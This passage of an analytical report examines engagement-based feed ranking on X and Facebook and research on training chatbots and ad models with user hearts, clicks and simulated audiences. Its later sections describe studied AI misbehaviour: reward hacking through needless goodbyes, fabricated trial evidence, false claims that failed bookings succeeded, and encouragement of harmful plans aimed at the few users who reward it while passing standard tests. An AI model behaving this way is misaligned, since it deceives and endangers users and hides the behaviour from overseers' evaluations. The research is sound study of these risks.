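- If one author has several posts in the running, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%.
- It can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place.
- It can move posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside material that is safe for brands.

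The weights have changed since 2023. The 2026 column draws on Antipov, JOPR and a marketing agency's guide, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). These sources agree where they overlap.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for an original post when both people follow each other |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | No separate weight |
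| Copy the link | No separate weight | 20 |
| Negative feedback short of a report | −74 | −31.2 (block) to −58.8 (mute) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights are hard to compare across columns because each reflects how rare an action is as well as how much the company values it. Within each column, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and usually has 10 times the weight in 2026. The largest positive weight is now for copying a link. That may favour useful posts that people send to friends, but people also share posts to mock them. Copied links can also bring new visitors to X, which gives the company a commercial reason to value them.

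The negative weights mostly protect the viewer. If the model predicts that a viewer will enjoy an insult, the formula can rank it highly for her however much it upsets its target. Antipov writes that, according to comments in X's code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it. A separate system filters out some posts that break or may break the rules, and it is stricter with posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Protection for anyone other than the viewer therefore depends largely on those rules.

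X now also rewards viewing time, at 0.004 for each second a person is predicted to spend on a post. If the prediction is in plain seconds, a predicted minute adds 0.24, about as much as a 5% chance of a reply. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Rewarding viewing time resembles YouTube's change in 2012 and has the same weakness, because people also linger over things they regret reading.

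Joint ownership probably made it easier for xAI and X to share engineers and servers. But xAI had already made Grok-1 public, so another network could have built a recommender like Phoenix from it. Training Phoenix on clicks doesn't change the Grok chatbot, because the two models have separate weights. Phoenix is therefore evidence that X used xAI's technology in its feed, but not that xAI trained Grok on users' reactions to the feed.

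### What researchers still cannot inspect

Outsiders can now read X's formula and run a small version of Phoenix, but they can't run the version that ranks people's feeds. X has not released the live model's trained weights, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code. It has also withheld the advertising auction, some of its safety-filter thresholds, and the instructions for the software that classifies posts.

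The missing model matters more than the missing code, because if X's feed favoured one political party, the cause could be patterns that Phoenix had learned from millions of users, which the code wouldn't show. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* made this point about the January release, and the problem remains in the August release. According to Narayanan, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the training data, since it records what individuals read and liked.

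Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the 2023 code was fake, though he called it "highly redacted". Social Media Today reported that the company never updated the code, so it went out of date. X's new tool shows individual users which labels have limited their posts' visibility, but not what the system amplifies overall. Researchers can learn more about amplification by collecting many users' feeds and comparing them with what those users would otherwise have seen.

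### Do people want what the formula chooses?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts at the top of Twitter users' algorithmic feeds with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The researchers recruited about 800 users in February 2023 and collected both sets of posts for each person. Participants then answered questions about each post, including whether it expressed anger, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results later.

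Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants said the posts the algorithm selected made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer its political posts to those in the chronological feed.

A ten-point difference is large enough to notice in a feed, but the chronological feed already contained many angry posts, because people who follow politics on Twitter choose many angry accounts themselves. The experiment measured reactions to single posts, so it can't show whether months of the engagement-based feed would change anyone's politics.

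Milli and colleagues also tested a ranking based on what participants said they wanted to see, rather than what they clicked on. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they agreed with, because people tend to say they don't want to read their opponents.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study that found a similar mismatch on X. Researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their "Following" and "For You" feeds. X was more likely to amplify a post into "For You" if it conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often reply because they are annoyed, and the software treats the reply as a sign of interest. Part of the gap might also arise because "For You" includes posts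 from people the user never chose to follow.

### When clicks and considered wishes differ

People sometimes click on things they wish they hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a platform that is designed to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. Its users have one set of preferences that is impulsive and can keep them scrolling, and another that reflects what they actually value.

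A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that each useful post is worth 3 to a reader, and that reading any post costs her 1 in time. She reads four useful posts and then, out of impulse, one useless one. The session is worth 12 − 5 = 7 to her. The platform now has two ways to get her to read ten posts instead of five:

- It can find her more useful posts. If she reads nine useful posts and one useless one, the session is worth 27 − 10 = 17.
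- It can make the useless posts harder to resist. If she reads four useful posts and six useless ones, the session is worth 12 − 10 = 2.

The platform counts ten posts in both sessions. If it can't tell them apart, it may treat the second as a success and go further in the same direction. Once she expects to read nine useless posts after the four useful ones, a session is worth 12 − 13 = −1, and she deletes the app. Engagement rises from five posts to ten, then drops to zero. The paper calls this going "cold turkey".

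In the earlier model of an eager chatbot, the harm from annoying people rose smoothly, so a developer could find the best setting by trying slightly higher and lower values. In this model, a company that tests each change for a week could see only improvements until its users start to leave, and by then the warning is too late. We can't tell from the model how common such users are, and a platform could learn something about what users want on reflection from surveys, or from what they do when it offers them a way to limit their own use.

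### Does restraint cost a network its users?

A social network loses little by cutting back on compelling but low-quality content if its users then stay for longer. The companies hold the best evidence on this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham and colleagues, was an attempt to make some of it public. It drew on a one-day workshop where 18 people, including academics and representatives of seven major platforms, discussed 20 propositions and looked for consensus.

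Social networks found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning that more people keep using the service. This suggests that engagement metrics capture more than bad habits. But networks could increase retention further by adding other signals, such as measures of a post's quality and survey answers about whether people want to see a particular item. Approval from people who usually disagree with one another was also a useful sign of quality.

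Notifications show why the length of a test matters. Analysts at Meta reported in 2022 that sending people fewer Facebook notifications reduced visits at first, but that use recovered and then rose by the end of a year-long experiment. A team with a quarterly target for visits would probably have abandoned the change.

Cunningham and colleagues also found limits to what better ranking can do. Changes to a feed can reduce how often people report bad experiences such as harassment, but they seldom shift well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Good alternatives to engagement are also technically difficult, because a network collects billions of clicks automatically but has to interrupt people to survey them, and few users touch the controls for adjusting their feeds. Some of the participants' employers had an interest in showing that ranking for quality is good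 for business, and much of the underlying data is private.

Limiting what a recommender rewards seems to hurt engagement more in some cases than in others. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, but Zuckerberg wouldn't make the wider change to reshares if it meant a material loss on the company's main metric.

### From choosing posts to writing them

A recommender can only show what people have posted, so it can't show an enraging lie about a local school until someone writes one. Over time, people learn what the recommender promotes and write more of it, as the Polish party did. A language model rewarded for clicks or reactions could write such material itself. It could also tailor its text to one reader, whereas a post is the same for everyone who sees it.

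Mistakes may also be harder to reverse in a language model than in a recommender. Facebook set the weight on angry reactions to zero, and the posts that had benefited lost their advantage the next time the software ranked them. A language model that has learned to provoke people has no equivalent number to change, so its developer would have to train the behavior out.

In other ways the language model's developer is better placed than the recommender's owner. A recommender has to rank millions of new posts a day on every subject, mostly by authors its owner doesn't control, so nobody can check them all for accuracy. The developer can pay experts to compare the model's answers, test it on questions with known answers, and correct it before release. It can also leave public reactions out of the reward, whereas a feed needs some prediction of what its users will want to see. The record of recommenders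 is therefore most relevant to a developer that lets public reactions replace those checks.

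## How can reactions and clicks become rewards for a language model?

Meta's researchers have published detailed accounts of training language models on what users do, such as leaving a heart on a chatbot's reply or clicking on an advertisement. In one experiment, rewarding a chatbot for hearts made it more affectionate, but it also kept saying goodbye. Knowing that a company trains on its users' reactions is therefore little help in predicting how its model will behave unless one also knows which reactions it rewards.

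### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used these hearts as a reward signal. They argued that the paid testers developers usually rely on may not want what ordinary users want.

They began by comparing three reactions to see which best predicted that a new user would stay, meaning they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in someone's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for how much the person had used the chatbot that day. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, they were 7% lower. These differences are modest. If 20 in 100 new users stay, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising the odds by 8% gives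 0.27, or about 21 users in 100.

The comparison doesn't show that leaving hearts makes people stay. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. If so, getting them to leave more hearts wouldn't make them more likely to return.

Users also leave hearts on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A reward model trained on ordinary messages could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore built a set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had a heart. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the user had left a heart. They then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model to estimate the probability of a heart.

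In the usual method, people choose between two answers to the same question. Here, each reply comes from a different conversation, so a heart might reflect the topic or the user's mood as much as the reply. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on yes-or-no labels. This model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs at picking the better of two answers.

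The finished reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it gave the first a higher score about 85% of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with how the rate of hearts had changed in live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

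### What the extra hearts cost

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three had a helpfulness reward based on testers' choices (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3). The hearts reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

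Meta then tried the three versions on real users, assigned at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals of test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
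| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at roughly 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version, and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

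Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, but the formula for comparing two answers can convert score gaps into preference rates. If the aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline on every prompt, testers would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 times in 100. With a similarly constant gap for the moderate version, the figure would be about 52.

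Both versions trained on hearts gave slightly more unsafe answers than the baseline, though Han and colleagues describe safety as largely maintained. One likely reason is that people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. If someone asks for help reading a partner's private messages, a refusal may be right and still get no heart. The reward model learned this pattern and gave low scores to some valid refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on the safety reward to counteract the effect.

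### Affection, time and return visits

The chatbot changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. When someone typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye again and again. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

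Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. In the earlier economic model, one number, *a*, stood for both flattering users and giving them reasons to stay. The hearts experiment shows that a chatbot can become warmer while doing less to prolong the conversation, so a fuller model would need separate numbers for affection and time.

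Meta's researchers chose hearts because they were linked with retention. That link may exist because contented users tend to end their chats with a friendly goodbye and a heart, while discontented users just leave. Hearts would then identify people who are likely to return, but a chatbot could collect more of them from contented users by saying goodbye sooner, without improving anything for the others. It might also cut short conversations that people were enjoying. The researchers didn't report whether retention or the length of conversations changed in the live test, so the effect on Meta's business could have been good or bad.

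*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that rewarded time more directly. The researchers worked with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Chai had no social network, and its chatbot was far weaker than today's. The researchers trained reward models on whether users sent another message and whether they pressed a button to replace the chatbot's reply with a new one. For each answer, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This changed which replies people saw but not the chatbot's weights.

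Chai ran a 30-day test with separate groups of new users and compared each group with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| The reward model favoured replies likely to | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Escape replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding another message alone lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest users, so a company that judged the three rewards by chat length would have picked the worst one for retention. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but both rewards did clearly better than the first.

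Chai's results also show why a company with many users has an advantage. Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. The advantage comes from having many chatbot conversations, not from owning a social network. This also applies to hearts, because Meta AI's users left them in chats with the bot.

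### Clicks as a reward for advertisements

Clicks on Facebook advertisements come from the network itself. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write advertisements people would click on. It powers a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. For example, a bookshop might type a line inviting people in at the weekend, then choose up to five versions to run. When the tool launched in November 2023, its model had only learned to imitate a set of rewritten advertisements.

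Click rates depend on the picture, the audience and the product as well as the words, so a bakery's advertisement might get more clicks than a law firm's even if the law firm's is better written. But some advertisers had already tested several texts for the same advertisement, with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers collected English texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in the text. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the same formula that developers use for testers' choices.

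Many of these preferences may reflect little more than chance. If one text gets 66 clicks from 2,000 views and another gets 62, the first counts as better. But two equally good texts with click rates of about 3% would often differ by ten clicks through chance alone. Facebook's software also directs views towards the versions that perform best, so the two texts may not have reached exactly the same people. The reward model picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of pairs not used in its training, compared with 50% for guessing.

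Training then adjusted the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the new version, and r is the reward model's score. Drift measures how far the model has moved from where it started. For a single text, it is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write that text, so a text that is now 20 times more likely has a drift of about 3. Length is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers set β and α to decide how much each penalty matters.

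Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A plain rewrite has a reward of 1.5, a drift of 1 and a length of 40 tokens, so it scores 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.0. A showier one has a reward of 1.8, a drift of 3 and a length of 80 tokens, so it scores 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.7. The showier rewrite has the higher reward, but its larger penalties give it the lower score.

The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even with both penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after enough training, although the reward kept rising. To choose a version from before the decline, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small comparison by people.

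### How much did AdLlama help?

Meta tested AdLlama from February to April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only by imitation. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions also make the rise in clicks harder to interpret, because Facebook favours the versions that do best. Having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

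Advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but the researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. A model rewarded for clicks might learn to arouse curiosity without interesting anyone in the product, much as YouTube's early ranking encouraged misleading thumbnails. One safeguard is that a person has to select each of AdLlama's texts before it runs. Advertisers have reason to reject text that embarrasses them or misdescribes what they sell, but less reason to reject text that is merely annoying.

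AdLlama depended on owning an advertising business more clearly than the hearts experiment depended on owning a social network. Meta could compare texts from many thousands of advertisers, while a single advertiser sees results only for its own advertisements. But a company that sells advertising on a search engine could collect similar pairs without a social network. AdLlama is a small, specialised model that few people would call a chatbot, so the test doesn't show that clicks shape how Meta AI talks.

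### Why one team at Meta limited its use of reactions

The fullest account of training a chatbot for engagement is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team openly aimed to increase how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. It tested each new version on some users for a week. Of the eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, seven beat the version they were compared with, by as much as 8.8% on regularity and 19.4% on amount of use.

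Even so, the team decided not to use people's reactions as a direct reward. It relied mainly on trained testers, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers had found several problems with reactions:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over useful questions.
- A thumbs-up often comes at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the reward favours flattery.
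- Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others. A reward model can therefore score a romantic role-play highly for its subject, whatever the quality of the reply.
- A user may react to something the chatbot said earlier, while the reward model credits its latest reply.

The second problem resembles the goodbyes in the hearts experiment, which suggests that it comes from how people use reactions in general, not from hearts in particular.

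Reactions still influenced the characters, but less directly. The team trained models to predict whether someone would continue the chat or leave a thumbs-up. It used these models' scores, along with the testers' preferences, to select good replies from several candidates, then trained the next version of the character model to imitate them. This influenced the character model less strongly than rewarding it for every predicted thumbs-up would have.

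A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. But real users used the new version about as regularly as the old one, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. The team concluded that it had pushed the model into writing replies that the reward model scored incorrectly, and afterwards kept the share of higher-scoring replies below 65%. Even a company that cared only about engagement would therefore have a reason not to push the reward as high as possible.

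Training for engagement also made the model worse at mathematics and coding. An early version scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general model it was based on. This may hardly matter in a character built for chat, but it would be a serious loss in a model that people use for work.

### When one company makes the posts and ranks them

With a feed of AI-made posts, a company could also train its model on people's reactions to the model's own posts. The model makes a post, the company's recommender decides who sees it, and people react. If the company trains the model on those reactions, the model learns to make posts that do well in the feed. Without that training, the recommender can still promote some AI posts over others, but the model doesn't change.

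The company could also train the model without waiting for anyone to react. Its recommender already predicts how each person will respond to a new post, so the model could write a thousand drafts and learn from the ones with the highest predictions. Chai did something similar with four drafts, though without retraining its chatbot. But choosing the highest predictions favors drafts that the recommender overrates. Suppose a thousand drafts are equally appealing, and the recommender's score for each is off by a random amount, typically one point. The top-scoring draft would be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, compared with about 1.0 if there were only four drafts.

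Showing the winning posts to real people would correct some of these mistakes, because the recommender could learn that the posts were less popular than it had predicted. But this feedback would correct only mistakes about how people react, so the model could still learn to make videos that people watch and later regret watching.

A closed loop can also reinforce a habit that nobody meant to reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A model that learns from a feed full of its own posts might reinforce its own habits in the same way.

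Meta has most of the parts for such a loop. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of short AI-made videos that would become more personalised over time. People can remix the videos and post the results to Instagram and Facebook as well. Vibes now also has its own app and website, where Meta allows only AI-generated videos. Instagram's software ranks recommended posts by how likely a person is to find them interesting or engage with them, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

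Models from Midjourney and Black Forest Labs initially supported Vibes, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *Meta Launches Vibes*. Meta would probably have needed those companies' cooperation to retrain the models on its users' reactions. In July 2026, Meta announced its own image and video models in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. With its own models, Meta can more easily feed users' reactions back into training. Muse Image can draw on Instagram for social context, but that doesn't require training on Instagram likes.

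That same month Meta launched Pocket, an app where people describe a small game, have AI build it, and share it in a feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Games could supply another kind of reward, such as how long people play, but the feed doesn't show that Meta uses such a reward.

The feed can also affect a model more slowly, by changing what users make. Users may make more of what the feed promotes, as the Polish party did on Facebook. If the company later trains a new model on the most popular videos, that model learns from the users' choices.

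### What OpenAI tried with Sora

OpenAI briefly had both a generator and a feed. In *Sora 2*, his post launching the app, chief executive Sam Altman described the danger of everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", where RL means reinforcement learning, or training by reward. His test was that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service.

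OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes how the feed chose which videos to show people. The feed could use a video's views, likes, comments and remixes, the viewer's own activity, and, unless the viewer switched it off, their ChatGPT history. OpenAI wanted the ranking to encourage people to make videos and not just scroll, and users could tell the feed what they were in the mood for. OpenAI did not describe training the video model on users' reactions.

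Owning both the video generator and the network gave OpenAI a safety advantage. Because people made every video inside Sora, OpenAI could block a harmful video before it was made. A network that accepts uploads usually has to find one afterward. OpenAI also scanned the feed and had people review reports, since its first checks could miss harmful videos.

The app didn't last long enough to show whether such a feed could stay useful. AP (2026) reported that it had alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere, although Axios also described a deal to license more than 200 Disney characters. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, about seven months after launch, and set 24 September as the end of access for outside developers, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company wanted to free up staff and computing power, so the closure is weak evidence about how the feed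 affected users and doesn't show that Sora failed Altman's six-month test.

### Which loops exist, and do they reach flagship models?

The documented system closest to a closed loop is the one behind Meta's AI characters. People talked to each version, their conversations and reactions helped to train the next, and live tests measured the new version's effect on engagement. In one test, training on chats with the latest version increased the amount of use by 10.6% compared with training on chats with older versions. However, this system learned from conversations with a chatbot rather than from posts that a recommender had spread through a feed.

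AdLlama's advertisements pass through Facebook's delivery system, but Meta trained the model in a single round on past advertisements written by people. The researchers suggest adding the results of AI-written advertisements and repeating the process. That would create a closed loop, in which Meta's model writes the text and Meta's software decides which versions people see. The companies' descriptions of the Vibes and Sora feeds show that AI made the posts and software ranked them. Both companies could have built a closed loop, but these descriptions aren't evidence that either did.

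The hearts experiment came closest to a flagship model, since Meta tested it on users of its main chatbot. But Han and colleagues report a test, not a permanent launch, and their results don't show how Meta trained its newer Muse models. OpenAI has said it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's main model, so a standalone developer has already trained a flagship partly on users' reactions.

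A developer has good reason not to use these rewards for coding and other work that a program can check. For tone and companionship, it could use them only to train a separate model, as Meta did with its characters, or give them a small weight when training its main model, as Meta did in the hearts experiment.

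## Does training for an audience's approval make models less honest or less safe?

A chatbot can earn a heart from a user with a good answer or with a pleasing but false one, and training that rewards hearts reinforces both equally. Researchers have tested how much approval training makes models tell pleasing falsehoods, mostly using other language models in place of a human audience. This is cheap and avoids exposing real people to manipulation, but it makes the experiments better evidence of what approval training can do than of what it has done to any commercial chatbot.

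### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou use the title phrase to mean competitive success that comes at the expense of a model's good behaviour.

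The audience was 20 invented people with short biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and each audience member wrote some thoughts about them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate the message the majority picked, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 people.

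Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the audience chose between messages from the trained model and the original, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as unsupported claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Setting and model | Contests won by the trained model | Problem counted | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
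| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in the elections setting and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often in their social media posts. All this happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

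The paper's summary reports relative increases, which makes the changes sound larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was in Qwen's posts, where the count went from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was about three more pitches in 1,024. The summary also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For example, it puts a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama trained with text feedback, beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, from Qwen trained with the simpler method. That Qwen run gained only 2.4% in votes.

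Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehoods. With text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate rose and Llama's fell, and the two ended at similar levels. One possible explanation is that this audience rewarded a certain amount of embellishment, and training moved each model towards it.

### What counted as disinformation?

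In one of the paper's examples, a news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. After training with text feedback, the model wrote a post that gave the number as 80, which El and Zou count as disinformation. The error matters in a report of deaths, but most people use "disinformation" for a falsehood that is meant to mislead, or at least one that would change what a reader believes about the event. A count that treats this post the same as an invented massacre doesn't measure how much harm the training did.

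El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 social media posts, and the verdicts matched on 18. This suggests that GPT-4o is reliable in obvious cases, but 20 posts are too few to show whether it wrongly flags 1% of honest posts or 4%. An error of that size could account for much of the difference between Qwen's two rates.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of by biographies. The models again became more popular, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The gains in popularity therefore look more robust than some of the harms.

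Finally, real people compared sales texts written by Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted what makes a sales pitch appealing, but it isn't evidence about honesty, because nobody asked these people whether the claims were true or showed that the false claims made the texts appealing. The comparison also didn't include the election messages or the social media posts.

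### When researchers can check every claim

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Fabrication was easier to identify in this setting because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence outside the list was invented. A larger model played the juror, and the reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

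When a juror started at a probability of 10%, the smaller model raised it by 49 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of a man accused of killing someone during a ghost scare, a model claimed that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing, which the evidence didn't establish. The models also fabricated more when the researchers had them sell a house or give nutrition advice instead.

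Honest methods such as logical argument also helped persuade the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventing evidence. Some of the fabrication was also not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

Unlike a prosecutor, a chatbot usually has no fixed goal, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to everyday conversation. The result is more relevant to uses where a company wants to change someone's mind, such as advertising.

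Both experiments used artificial audiences. *KARMA* (2026) based its reward on real votes, the karma points that Reddit users give one another's posts. On a standard test of truthfulness, all six models in the version labelled "benign" got worse, while in the version labelled "toxic" three got worse and three got better. The paper suggests that the training method, rather than the votes, may have caused the declines by making the models forget things they knew. The models were also small and mostly old, so the result is only weak evidence of how training on likes would affect a frontier model.

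### Targeting the few users who reward it

Average scores can hide harm if a model behaves badly only with certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to these users and was then trained to make the replies they liked more likely.

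In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training.

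The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful plans, while the others gave better feedback for sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful encouragement in 90% of its conversations with 2% of its users. That is 1.8% of all conversations, which a random sample could easily miss. A standard safety test may miss the behavior completely if none of its questions contain the cues that identify those users. When Williams and colleagues gave the 2% model standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model.

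The experiment had no real users, and it assumed that some people reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The result requires only a small minority of such people, which is plausible. It is less clear whether a modern chatbot would learn the same behaviour, because its developer would combine thumbs-up ratings with many other rewards. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are much smaller than a frontier model.

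Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid tester who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on testers in general. When users judge their own conversations, the model can adapt to each person. Public replies on a social network probably fall between these cases. Most of the likes come from onlookers, but a thread often reveals their politics, and the network has much more information about them than a tester's employer would have about the tester.

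### How a slight preference for agreement grows

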